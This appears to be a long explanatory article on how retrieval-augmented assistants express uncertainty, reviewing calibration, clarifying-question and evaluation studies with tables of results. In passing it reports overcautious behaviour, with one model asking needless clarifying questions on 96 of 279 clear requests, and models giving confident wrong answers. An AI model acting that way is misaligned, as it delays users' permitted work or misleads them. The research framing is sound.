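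A model's verbal confidence can contain information that agreement among its sampled answers does not. Julka asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probability that each saved answer was right. With graph retrieval, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an overall AUROC of 0.69. They did best on the two HotpotQA sets, at 0.72 and 0.77, where they were more accurate than the spread of the samples. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several steps, the AUROC was about chance, at 0.49.

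The biggest difference appeared in the restricted clinical test, where the spread of the answers had an AUROC of only 0.23 and the model's own estimates reached 0.89. The low score means that wrong answers usually varied less than right ones. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong answers each time, but when asked directly, it rated them as less likely to be right. So asking a model to rate its answer can sometimes reveal doubt that repeating the original question does not.

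Work on smaller models suggests one reason such estimates can fail. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions without documents and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and measured how this changed the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

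Researchers focused on cases where the correct answer made the model much less confident, and found that the components responsible were mainly a few feed-forward layers and attention heads in the middle and later parts of the network. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

The researchers next tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer by replacing Qwen's wrong answers in four ways. In one case, Qwen had answered that Henry Feilden was an architect, but he was a politician. The last column shows the average change in the preference for high numbers across all cases tested.

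| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whether its answer was replaced with a true, false or absurd one. Mostly the same components were responsible for the drop each time. The model seems to have been confident in these cases because the answer was its own.

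This is limited evidence about confidence in general because the researchers chose questions on which the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. They were therefore unlikely to find that these components raise confidence when an answer is correct. On other questions, the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were all different. So the models have some components that respond to better answers, or at least to different ones. The experiments also used small models without retrieval, so larger assistants that answer from retrieved documents may behave differently.

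If a model's confidence depends mostly on the answer it has already given, asking "How sure are you?" after a misreading is unlikely to help. The model would be rating "Quvenzhané Wallis" as an answer to the question it thinks the user asked. It might be more useful to ask the model which film the user meant and what in the question shows this, though none of these studies tested such a prompt.

Lowering a model's confidence is easier than making it informative. Zhao and colleagues reduced Llama's ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020 by weakening the signal from the components they had found. The Brier score fell too, but only from 0.495 to 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always gave its confidence as 20% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The corrected Llama could therefore be giving nearly the same low figure every time. Simply rescaling its original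 confidence figures, using answers already marked right or wrong, reduced the ECE to 0.008. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence better, but this helps with misreadings only if the training counts them as errors.

### What a supporting passage does to confidence

Adding documents to the prompt can change a model's confidence scores a great deal. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied how many passages contained the answer to a short factual question. The passages without the answer resembled the question in wording or meaning, so they were not easy to dismiss. The team tested Llama models in English and Qwen models in Chinese, mostly with about 7 billion parameters.

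The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for two kinds of confidence. Agreement is the share of 16 sampled answers that match the most common one, and stated confidence comes from one of the study's four prompts. The researchers left out refusals.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama, agreement | Llama, stated | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
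| 10 without the answer | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 with the answer, 9 without | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 with the answer, 5 without | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 with the answer, 19 without | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

A single passage containing the answer greatly improved the agreement scores, even when the other 19 passages were unhelpful. Ten unhelpful passages made the scores worse than having no passages, and the models became strongly overconfident. Stated confidence followed a less regular pattern. For instance, Llama's score improved when it received ten unhelpful passages.

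Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are well calibrated when a supporting passage is present. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Of the answers Qwen2.5 7B gave, 41% were right without passages and 86% were right when one of ten passages supported the answer. With that rise in accuracy, the Brier score of a model that always reported 90% confidence would fall from 0.48 to 0.12, almost the same change as in the Brier score for Qwen's stated confidence. The passage may have made Qwen more accurate without making it much better at judging its own answers.

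With ten unhelpful passages, Qwen also refused 36.3% of the questions that the researchers thought it knew enough to answer, compared with 2.7% when it had no passages. Joren and colleagues had instead found that models abstained less once they had documents. Many of their documents contained the answer, which may explain the difference, although the models and prompts differed too.

A page about the wrong film would probably affect confidence in the same way as a supporting passage, because it gives a definite answer. If a developer checks calibration only on questions where retrieval worked, the score will look more reliable than it is.

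Zhou and colleagues also compared a model's uncertainty with and without the passages. When all ten passages were unhelpful, this comparison helped the system decide when to rely on the model's memory. The share of correct answers and justified refusals rose from 43.7% with a simple cut-off on uncertainty to 52.3% with the comparison.

The same comparison might expose some misreadings. If the model names several actresses from memory but only Wallis after reading the passages, the passages have settled a choice that the question left open. However, uncertainty would also drop if the passages supplied a fact the model didn't know, so a developer would need to compare the answers as well as the scores.

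### Keeping several answers in play

A system can also express doubt by keeping more than one answer. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers. They took questions from eight collections, in fields such as health care, programming and mathematics, and made them multiple-choice. Llama 3.1 8B assigned a probability to each option, and the method kept every option above a threshold.

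The researchers use other questions with known answers to set the threshold so that the right option stays in the set about 90% of the time. If the threshold is 0.2 and the four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the top two. If one option has a probability of 0.9, the set contains only that one, so a larger set means more uncertainty.

Retrieval usually raised accuracy and shrank the set of options, but not always. On fact-checking questions from conversations, ordinary RAG raised accuracy from 47% to 72% and reduced the average set from 2.55 options to 2.05. On health questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, but the set stayed about the same size, at 2.62 options without retrieval and 2.65 with it.

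The researchers then added ten randomly chosen documents to each search on three of the collections. Most RAG methods became less accurate and less certain on two of these. Their lower certainty is safer than the overconfidence Zhou and colleagues found, and the difference probably arose because random documents seldom look like an answer. The extra documents made little difference on the third collection, a set of programming questions that the model answered well without help.

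Another test showed that a confidence score can mislead a model. Nguyen and colleagues included the model's earlier confidence figures in the prompt but replaced the figure for its top-rated option with a lower one. The question, options and documents stayed the same. Most of the RAG methods became less accurate and less certain, so a system that passes scores from one step to the next can also pass on an error.

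For an ambiguous question, a set of answers would be more useful than a single percentage. But an ordinary assistant would have to come up with the alternatives itself, without the options that the multiple-choice format supplies. The 90% target is also an average over many questions. A system could include the right answer in its set for every clear question, omit it for every misread one, and still meet the target if no more than a tenth of the questions were misread.

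### Changing the search as well as the answer

If all the samples agree because they share a context, one remedy is to change the context. R2C, which Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi proposed in 2025, slightly changes the retrieval and reasoning steps and measures how much the answers vary. According to Julka, this captures uncertainty in the retriever as well as in the model. Julka's own measurements keep the search fixed, so they can show that the answers are stable but not how easily a different search would change them.

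Varying the search query as well as sampling several answers is the approach most likely to expose a misreading when the passages support the wrong answer. With the earlier rewritten query, "Annie 2014 film cast", all five sampled answers are Wallis, so the entropy is 0. If the system also varies the query, some versions may leave out the year and find the other films. Three answers of Wallis, one of Quinn and one of Morton would give an entropy of 0.95 nats.

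The result depends on what the system changes. New wording that keeps "2014" would lead back to the same page, and a retriever that favours the most familiar answer might return that page however the query is worded. Removing details can make a clear question look ambiguous. If the user did ask about the 1999 film, a query without the year could bring up all three actresses. The system would need to keep the details in the user's question and vary only those it had added.

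Julka suggests a related test for cases like the Osireion. When the answers agree but another check flags a problem, the system could hide the entity that the search keeps returning to and try again. With Ramesses II hidden, the search might find Seti I. Julka hasn't tested this, and it isn't clear how the system should interpret the result, because hiding the source of a correct answer could change that answer too.

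## Can models be trained to show their confusion?

Confidence scores describe how a model already behaves. Developers can also train a model to behave differently, but much ordinary training and testing rewards guessing over admitting doubt.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

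A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t can set c / (1 + c) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

c = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

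*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading on the main benchmarks sustains hallucination because it rewards models for guessing. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in each test's instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. It is less clear how much the incentive to guess matters in training, since right-or-wrong rewards barely changed how often the Tülu 3 models declined to answer.

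The penalty also does little to discourage guessing on ambiguous questions. In the example where 80 of every 100 users mean the 2014 *Annie*, answering "Quvenzhané Wallis" to all 100 users scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points, which is better than abstaining. If the answer key lists only Wallis, the same policy scores all 100 points, even though 20 users got the wrong name.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence figure

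Instead of penalising every wrong answer equally, a developer can make the penalty depend on how sure the model claimed to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence figure together. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

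Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model reports a confidence of exactly p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some calibration penalties lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would gain by giving it.

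RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns a slightly positive reward on average if the model reports 5% confidence. A developer who wants to withhold such guesses still needs a filter such as selective generation.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither. The table compares this model's HotpotQA results with those of a version trained only to answer correctly.

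| Measure | Trained only to be right | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average length of reply, in tokens | 92 | 249 |

The model trained only to be right scored like one that always claims 100% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score both matched its error rate, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

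RLCR mostly corrected the model's overall level of confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always claimed 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, so only the further drop to 0.21 came from telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answer was badly calibrated, but it ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72.

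Much of the extra length comes from a passage in which the model analyses its own uncertainty. Without this passage, the RLCR model used only 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis barely improved its calibration (ECE 0.34), so the reward mattered far more than the written analysis.

The training carried over only partly to six other question sets, where expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary model. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to one question from outside the training data, the confidence figures for the different answers often added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

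### Training confidence on noisy passages

RLCR removed useful paragraphs but added no false ones. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first measured how false and irrelevant passages affect stated confidence. It gave two models the passage with the answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about a third, but average confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

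NOVA trains a model to follow three rules. If a passage contradicts the correct one, the model should rely on its own memory. If a passage is irrelevant, the model should ignore it. If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory. The model generates its own training data in four steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes false, related and irrelevant passages for HotpotQA questions, and the researchers put these into the prompt, with or without the passage that has the answer.
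2. The model writes several responses to each prompt. In each one it judges whether each passage answers the question and whether the passages point to one answer, then gives its own answer and a confidence figure.
3. Software discards responses that misjudge the passages or ignore the rules. From the rest, it keeps the response whose confidence best fits the outcome.
4. The model trains on about 2,000 of these responses by supervised fine-tuning, which means learning to imitate them.

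The table gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over four question sets. The middle column shows results for models given the rules in the prompt but no extra training.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | NOVA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411, 0.605 | 0.314, 0.667 | 0.266, 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366, 0.730 | 0.323, 0.697 | 0.264, 0.768 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.407, 0.657 | 0.373, 0.615 | 0.311, 0.679 |
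| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.437, 0.654 | 0.388, 0.571 | 0.344, 0.723 |

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the gap between confidence and accuracy, about half as much as training did. But in three of the four models, it also made confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well. Training improved both measures. It also helped when a real retriever supplied the passages, reducing Llama's ECE from 0.472 to 0.193. Average accuracy held steady or rose in three of the four models.

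All four averages in the last column still exceed 0.25, which the researchers cite as the threshold for unsatisfactory calibration. The four models are also small and old by current standards.

The training data omit a case that matters for silent failures, in which every passage supports the same wrong answer. Whenever a false passage appeared, the passage with the right answer appeared too, so the model could learn to detect a conflict. There is no conflict to detect when a user means the 1999 *Annie* and every retrieved page is about the 2014 film. If the pages covered two of the films, the model might detect a disagreement and lower its confidence, but it would be more useful to explain that both pages are right about different films.

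### Rewarding a list of readings

Unlike a confidence figure, a list of interpretations can show the user which detail is missing. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to list up to five interpretations of a question, each with an answer, using a reward that depends on the kind of question.

For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the accepted answers that the reply includes. If the accepted answers to "Who played Annie?" are Quinn, Morton and Wallis, a reply that lists two of them scores 2/3. For a clear question, the reward is precision, the share of the listed answers that are right. A reply that lists the right answer and two wrong ones scores 1/3. The training data only has to include the accepted answers, so nobody has to write out the possible interpretations of each question.

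The first task was answering questions about a passage during a conversation. In one example, the passage lists several states that ruled Silesia, and the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" The second was writing database queries. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers.

Ambiguous questions were a minority in both training sets, so the researchers repeated them until they outnumbered clear ones by three to one. The table shows the effect. "All found" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the reply contained every accepted answer, and "precision" is the percentage of answers to clear questions that were right.

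| Version of Qwen3 4B | Conversation: all found | Conversation: precision | Database: all found | Database: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Reward training, original mix | 15.5 | 82.1 | 9.2 | 81.7 |
| Reward training, 3:1 mix | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |

With the original training mix, the model learned to give one answer in most cases. With the 3:1 mix, it found far more of the possible readings, but in conversation it also gave unnecessary answers to clear questions. Its replies included the right answer for 90.9% of those clear questions, so a precision of 40.7% implies that the replies typically contained at least one extra answer. A developer can change the mix to adjust the balance between finding more readings and giving fewer unnecessary answers.

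In a later version of the paper, the researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on the database task, using only a prompt. It found all the accepted answers for at most 16.0% of the ambiguous questions. Difficulty writing queries explains little of this, since it wrote the right one for over 80% of the clear questions at its higher effort settings. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on the same kinds of ambiguity as in the test. On a second database benchmark that it hadn't trained on, the small model found all the answers 49.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the best model tested without this training, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters.

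Repeated sampling was a poor substitute for training. When asked for a single answer, the untrained model gave all the accepted answers to 10.6% of the ambiguous conversation questions in one attempt and to only 18.7% over ten attempts. On the database task, ten attempts never produced all the accepted answers to a question. The model kept giving the same interpretation, so checking whether its samples agreed would not have revealed the ambiguity.

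Human reviewers judged that about nine in ten interpretations matched the answers paired with them, though some were as vague as "The question is ambiguous". In both tasks the prompt already contained the passage or a description of the database, so the experiments don't show what happens when a retriever finds material for only one interpretation.

### Training a small model to ask

Models rarely ask clarifying questions by default, so *A Small Model Asks Better*, the IBM paper discussed earlier, uses a separate small model to check each question before the search and again before the answer. The small model outputs the word "CLEAR" or a clarifying question. IBM trained it by supervised fine-tuning on 3,509 conversations and tested it on another 383.

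The most important training examples were clear questions that looked ambiguous. For example, a user might ask, "When are the services of this division available?" after mentioning that they work in the Northeast division. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each model classified correctly, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Model | Ambiguous (104) | Clear (200) | Clear but looks ambiguous (79) |
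|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, prompt only | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt only | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 7 of the ambiguous questions and the fine-tuned model missed 9. But GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged 96 of the 279 clear questions for clarification, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. When IBM trained a similar small model without examples that only look ambiguous, the model's accuracy on such examples fell from 87.3% to 35.4%.

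The fine-tuned model's questions also included more of the possible options when it had retrieved documents, with 90.7% compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An incomplete list can mislead, because a user offered only the 1982 and 2014 films may conclude that the assistant knows of no others.

Some of these scores probably overstate how well the method works. With documents in the prompt, the fine-tuned model classified all 196 cases correctly, but it may have learned to recognise differences in style. Annotators wrote the ambiguous questions specially and added them to existing conversations, whereas the clear questions were already part of such conversations. The labels for the hardest cases are also uncertain. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 cases and disagreed on four, all among the 20 clear questions that look ambiguous. A related model scored 92.6% on banking conversations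 and 90.2% on telecommunications, neither of which was in its training data, but IBM built those tests in much the same way.

### Whose confusion should a clarifying question resolve?

A model may be confused because the user's words have several meanings, or because it lacks the knowledge or documents to answer a clear question. Clarifying what the user meant helps only in the first case.

Models often confuse missing documents with ambiguous questions. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the best yoga class in New York but receives documents about classes in London. The model may then ask whether the user means London. The researchers tested models on 650 cases in which the difficulty came from an ambiguous question, missing documents or the model's own limited ability. GPT-4o correctly identified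 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents. When it attributed the difficulty to an ambiguous question, it was right 41% of the time, hardly better than chance, since 38% of the benchmark's questions were ambiguous. GPT-4o is now an old model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's needless questions suggest that the problem persists.

Tang and colleagues instead base the decision to ask on how many of the valid answers a model can supply (model ambiguity), not on how many exist (world ambiguity). The two kinds of ambiguity need different detectors. Most of the existing methods they tested performed close to chance at detecting model ambiguity.

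By their definition of a good clarification, the clarified question must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Two clarifications count as the same if they lead to the same answer, so if one actress had starred in all three *Annie* films, there would be no reason to ask which film the user meant.

Using model ambiguity as a training target, though, would teach a model with information about only one of the *Jungle Book* films to answer without warning that the question is ambiguous. The definition also leaves out readings that a model can identify but cannot answer. These are useful to an assistant with a search tool, which can look up the second film's cast once it has identified that the film exists.

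World ambiguity is hard to train for in its own way, because recognizing it can require facts the model doesn't have. When Saparina and Lapata trained their small model on AmbigQA without documents, its F1 score on the ambiguous questions was only 13.6 out of 100, partly because it didn't know the answers. Retrieval could supply many of them. It therefore seems better to base the decision to ask the user on the question's wording, and to search when the model lacks knowledge. If a search can't fill the gap, the assistant can still mention that another film exists.

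### What each method costs the user

Needless clarifying questions add up because most user questions are clear. Suppose 20 of every 100 user questions are ambiguous and the other 80 are like the ordinary clear ones in IBM's test. GPT-5.6 Sol would ask roughly 19 useful clarifying questions and 22 needless ones. The fine-tuned model would ask roughly 18 useful ones and almost no needless ones, if its accuracy held up outside the test.

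A list of readings avoids the extra turn but makes replies longer. The list is easy to use when the answers are names, but harder when each answer is a paragraph or when the user has to work out which database query matches what they meant.

Abstention loses right answers most directly. If a well-calibrated model must withhold any answer it is less than 75% sure of, and it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, it should withhold them all. This prevents 30 errors but also discards 70 right answers. RLCR and NOVA largely avoid this loss because the model still answers, but the user has to decide how to act on a figure of 70% and can't tell from it what to check.

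### Ambiguous and noisy questions, but not misread ones

None of the four studies tested its method on questions that a model had misread. RLCR's questions lacked evidence, NOVA's came with false or useless passages, and the other two methods dealt with questions that were ambiguous or only looked ambiguous. IBM's hard examples come closest, since a model that asks "Which division?" after the user has named one has failed to understand a clear request. But the user can see that error and repeat the name.

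The Duke experiment on lazy grounding suggests how a developer could build suitable training data. It pairs each original question with a neighbouring question, pages that answer the neighbour, and a record of both answers. If training marked the neighbour's answer as wrong, the model would lose 0.81 points under RLCR's reward whenever it gave that answer with 90% confidence. The penalty would favour comparing the conditions in the question with those on the page. Prompting the model to make the same check worked only in part.

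Such data would cover misreadings that the user's words rule out, but "Who played Annie?" could refer to any of the three films. For that question, a calibration reward could at best teach the model to report how often users mean the 2014 film, while a reward for listing possible readings could teach it to name the actresses from the other two films as well.

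## Which tests can find silent failures before release?

After training a model to express uncertainty, a developer still has to test whether it does. Most public tests of search assistants measure accuracy, but an assistant can become more accurate while its answers become harder to verify.

### What an accuracy audit leaves out

The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, for The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and repeated them in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's 2026 reprint of the Times article, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

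Reports disagree about what that second pair of figures measures. *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* (Sims) gives them as shares of all searches. Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), is the original source and matches neither version. The figures are shares of all overviews, correct or not, on only 158 questions, those for which Oumi could assess the overview and its citations in both rounds. Since 89% of the overviews were correct in the first round and 94% in the second, the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

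Oumi could assess 1,609 questions in the February round. Of the overviews for these questions, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. Oumi checked each claim mainly against the cited passages, so it could count a claim as unsupported even when Google's model had based it on supporting text elsewhere on the same page.

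This may partly explain why a larger audit found a lower rate of problems. WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, reports that researchers there ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. They checked 98,020 claims against the cited web pages. About 11% lacked support or contradicted the pages, compared with 33% of claims in Oumi's audit. The two audits also used very different searches.

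Google objected that Oumi's questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors, and that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that at least one AI model had failed each SimpleQA question in a preliminary test, so the questions are harder than average. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA results on Google's fact-checked version of the benchmark. This reply addresses the errors in the answer key but not the complaint about real searches, because Google's version uses a subset of the same questions.

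Neither audit shows how many errors were misreadings. For example, one overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The right year was 1986, and one of the overview's sources gave both. A second overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of inductees, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. A third named the Neuse as the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, instead of the Little River. The Goldsboro error could be a misreading, if the system failed to account for the word "west", but all three errors count the same in an accuracy score.

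Checking citations doesn't separate them either, because a page can support an answer to the wrong question. In the wrong overviews that Oumi assessed, the cited sources supported about half the claims.

### Seven versions of one question

A developer can find out which errors are misreadings by testing several versions of a question that differ in one respect. The table shows an example for a system whose documents include the cast lists of all three *Annie* films.

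| Version | Example | Good reply | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Who played Annie in the 1999 television film?" | Alicia Morton | A wrong answer or needless doubt on an easy question |
| Ambiguous | "Who played Annie?" | Three names with their films, one name with its film, or a question about which film | An unstated guess about what the user means |
| Disambiguated | "I've just watched the 1999 *Annie*. Who played her?" | Alicia Morton | Losing a detail, or asking for one the user has given |
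| One constraint changed | "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" | Aileen Quinn | Giving the answer to a neighbouring question |
| False premise | "Why did Alicia Morton turn down the part of Annie in the 1999 film?" | She played the part | Explaining something that never happened |
| Supporting passage removed | The clear question, with no document that names the 1999 lead | The documents do not name her, or an answer that the model says comes from memory | Guessing, or copying a name from another film |
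| Misspelt | "Who playd Anie in the 1999 televison film?" | Alicia Morton | A search that fails because of spelling |

No study described so far combines all seven versions, but many use one or two. A developer could build and run a set with all seven in five steps.

1. Take a real question and write down what the user meant, the right answer and the answers to neighbouring questions.
2. Write the other versions and have a second person check them, because a careless edit can make a clear question ambiguous.
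3. Run each version in a new conversation, so that one version doesn't supply a detail that another leaves out.
4. Save the rewritten query and the retrieved passages along with the reply.
5. Run each failed question again with the right passages in the prompt. If the reply is now correct, the fault probably lies in the search.

Misreadings are easier to recognise if testers write down the answers to similar questions in advance. If the system answers "Quvenzhané Wallis" to the question about the 1999 film, it has probably answered the question about the 2014 film instead. A name from none of the three films would suggest a different fault. The Duke experiment with planted pages used the same idea to count the answers adopted from those pages.

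Comparing versions also limits the influence of wording, which made some probes for unanswerable questions look better than they were. The clear question and the version with the passage removed use the same words, so a system can only tell them apart by reading its documents. For this to work, the developer has to remove every passage that gives the answer, including copies on other pages.

### Scoring the replies

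A single accuracy figure would hide most of what this set can reveal. Three scores are more useful:

- The silent failure rate is the share of questions that get a wrong answer with no warning.
- The needless flag rate is the share of questions with a clear, available answer on which the system still asks, declines or expresses doubt.
- The wrong-reason rate is the share of justified flags that name the wrong problem.

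Suppose a user asks who played the lead in the 1999 film, and the retrieved documents don't include the name. Answering "Quvenzhané Wallis" is a silent failure. Asking "Which film do you mean?" is a flag for the wrong reason, because the user has already named the film. The correct answer is "These documents do not name the lead of the 1999 film." That answer would be a needless flag if the documents included the cast list.

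Two systems can have equal accuracy but very different silent failure rates. If each gets 9 of 100 questions wrong, both are 91% accurate. But if one warns the user about 7 of its errors and the other warns about none, their silent failure rates are 2% and 9%.

A test should count a warning as a flag only if the warning depends on the question. Google prints "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" below every AI Overview. If a test counted that notice as a flag, it would find no silent failures in AI Overviews, even though the notice doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

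Ambiguous questions need separate treatment because a reply such as "Quvenzhané Wallis", which doesn't state how it interprets the question, is right for some users and wrong for others. The tester can count such replies as unstated guesses and then estimate how many users they would mislead.

### Changing the wording of the question

Published tests cover parts of this design. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how changes in wording affect four retrievers and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all now old. GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, wordier or less clear, and software added typing errors to about 10% or 25% of the words. Each question had five variants of each kind.

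The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant passages that appeared among the first five results, for two of the retrievers. BGE compares meanings using embeddings, while BM25 compares words. The general questions are ones people had asked Google.

| Change to the question | BGE, general | BM25, general | BGE, biomedical | BM25, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
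| More formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| Long-winded | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Less clear | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Errors in 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
| Errors in 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

Typing errors in a quarter of the words nearly halved BGE's recall on the general questions. BM25's performance dropped most on wordy biomedical questions, probably because the extra words matched irrelevant pages.

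Perçin and colleagues also ran the models with only the correct passages in the prompt. The models then mostly handled light typing errors, but unclear wording still lowered their scores. On the general questions, the whole system's performance largely followed the retriever's. On the biomedical questions, changes in style and clarity seemed to affect the answering model more than the retriever. A developer who tests only the retriever could therefore miss a weakness in the answering model.

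The study is less informative about silent failures because its score depends only on whether the original answer appears in the reply, so a sensible clarifying question would score zero, the same as a confident wrong answer. Many of the "ambiguous" variants also still have only one reasonable meaning. For example, "when does the cannes film festival take place" became "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"

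### Changing the documents

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) alters the documents as well as the questions, and gives an assistant credit for admitting that an answer is missing. Its software generates test questions from any collection of documents. GPT-4.1 extracts facts from the documents and links those that share a person, company or other entity. A model then writes questions about single or linked facts, and the software discards those that Claude 3.5 Haiku rates poorly. The researchers produced 48,322 questions from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, and used 6,000 for testing.

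One test used the correct passage with only the answer deleted. Another used the correct passage after a model had translated it into another language and back, which changed the wording but kept the answer. The evaluation also used passages from three real retrievers.

To pass, a model that knew the answer without documents had to give that answer, regardless of what the passages contained. If the model didn't know the answer, it had to answer correctly when the passages contained it and reply "no such info" when they didn't.

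The table shows the share of replies that passed for four of the nine models.

| Model | Question changed | Documents changed | Real retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |

The results only partly support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that altered documents are consistently the weakest point. Seven of the nine models did worst with altered documents, but GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with real retrieval.

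The instructions may also have lowered the document scores. The prompt required models to answer strictly from the passages, and one of its examples gave "no such info" as the right reply when a passage lacked the answer. A model that followed this example would fail the test whenever it could have answered from memory. The scores therefore mix silent failures with cautious replies that a developer might prefer. The test also has no ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether a model detects a second reading.

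### Unanswerable questions from a system's own documents

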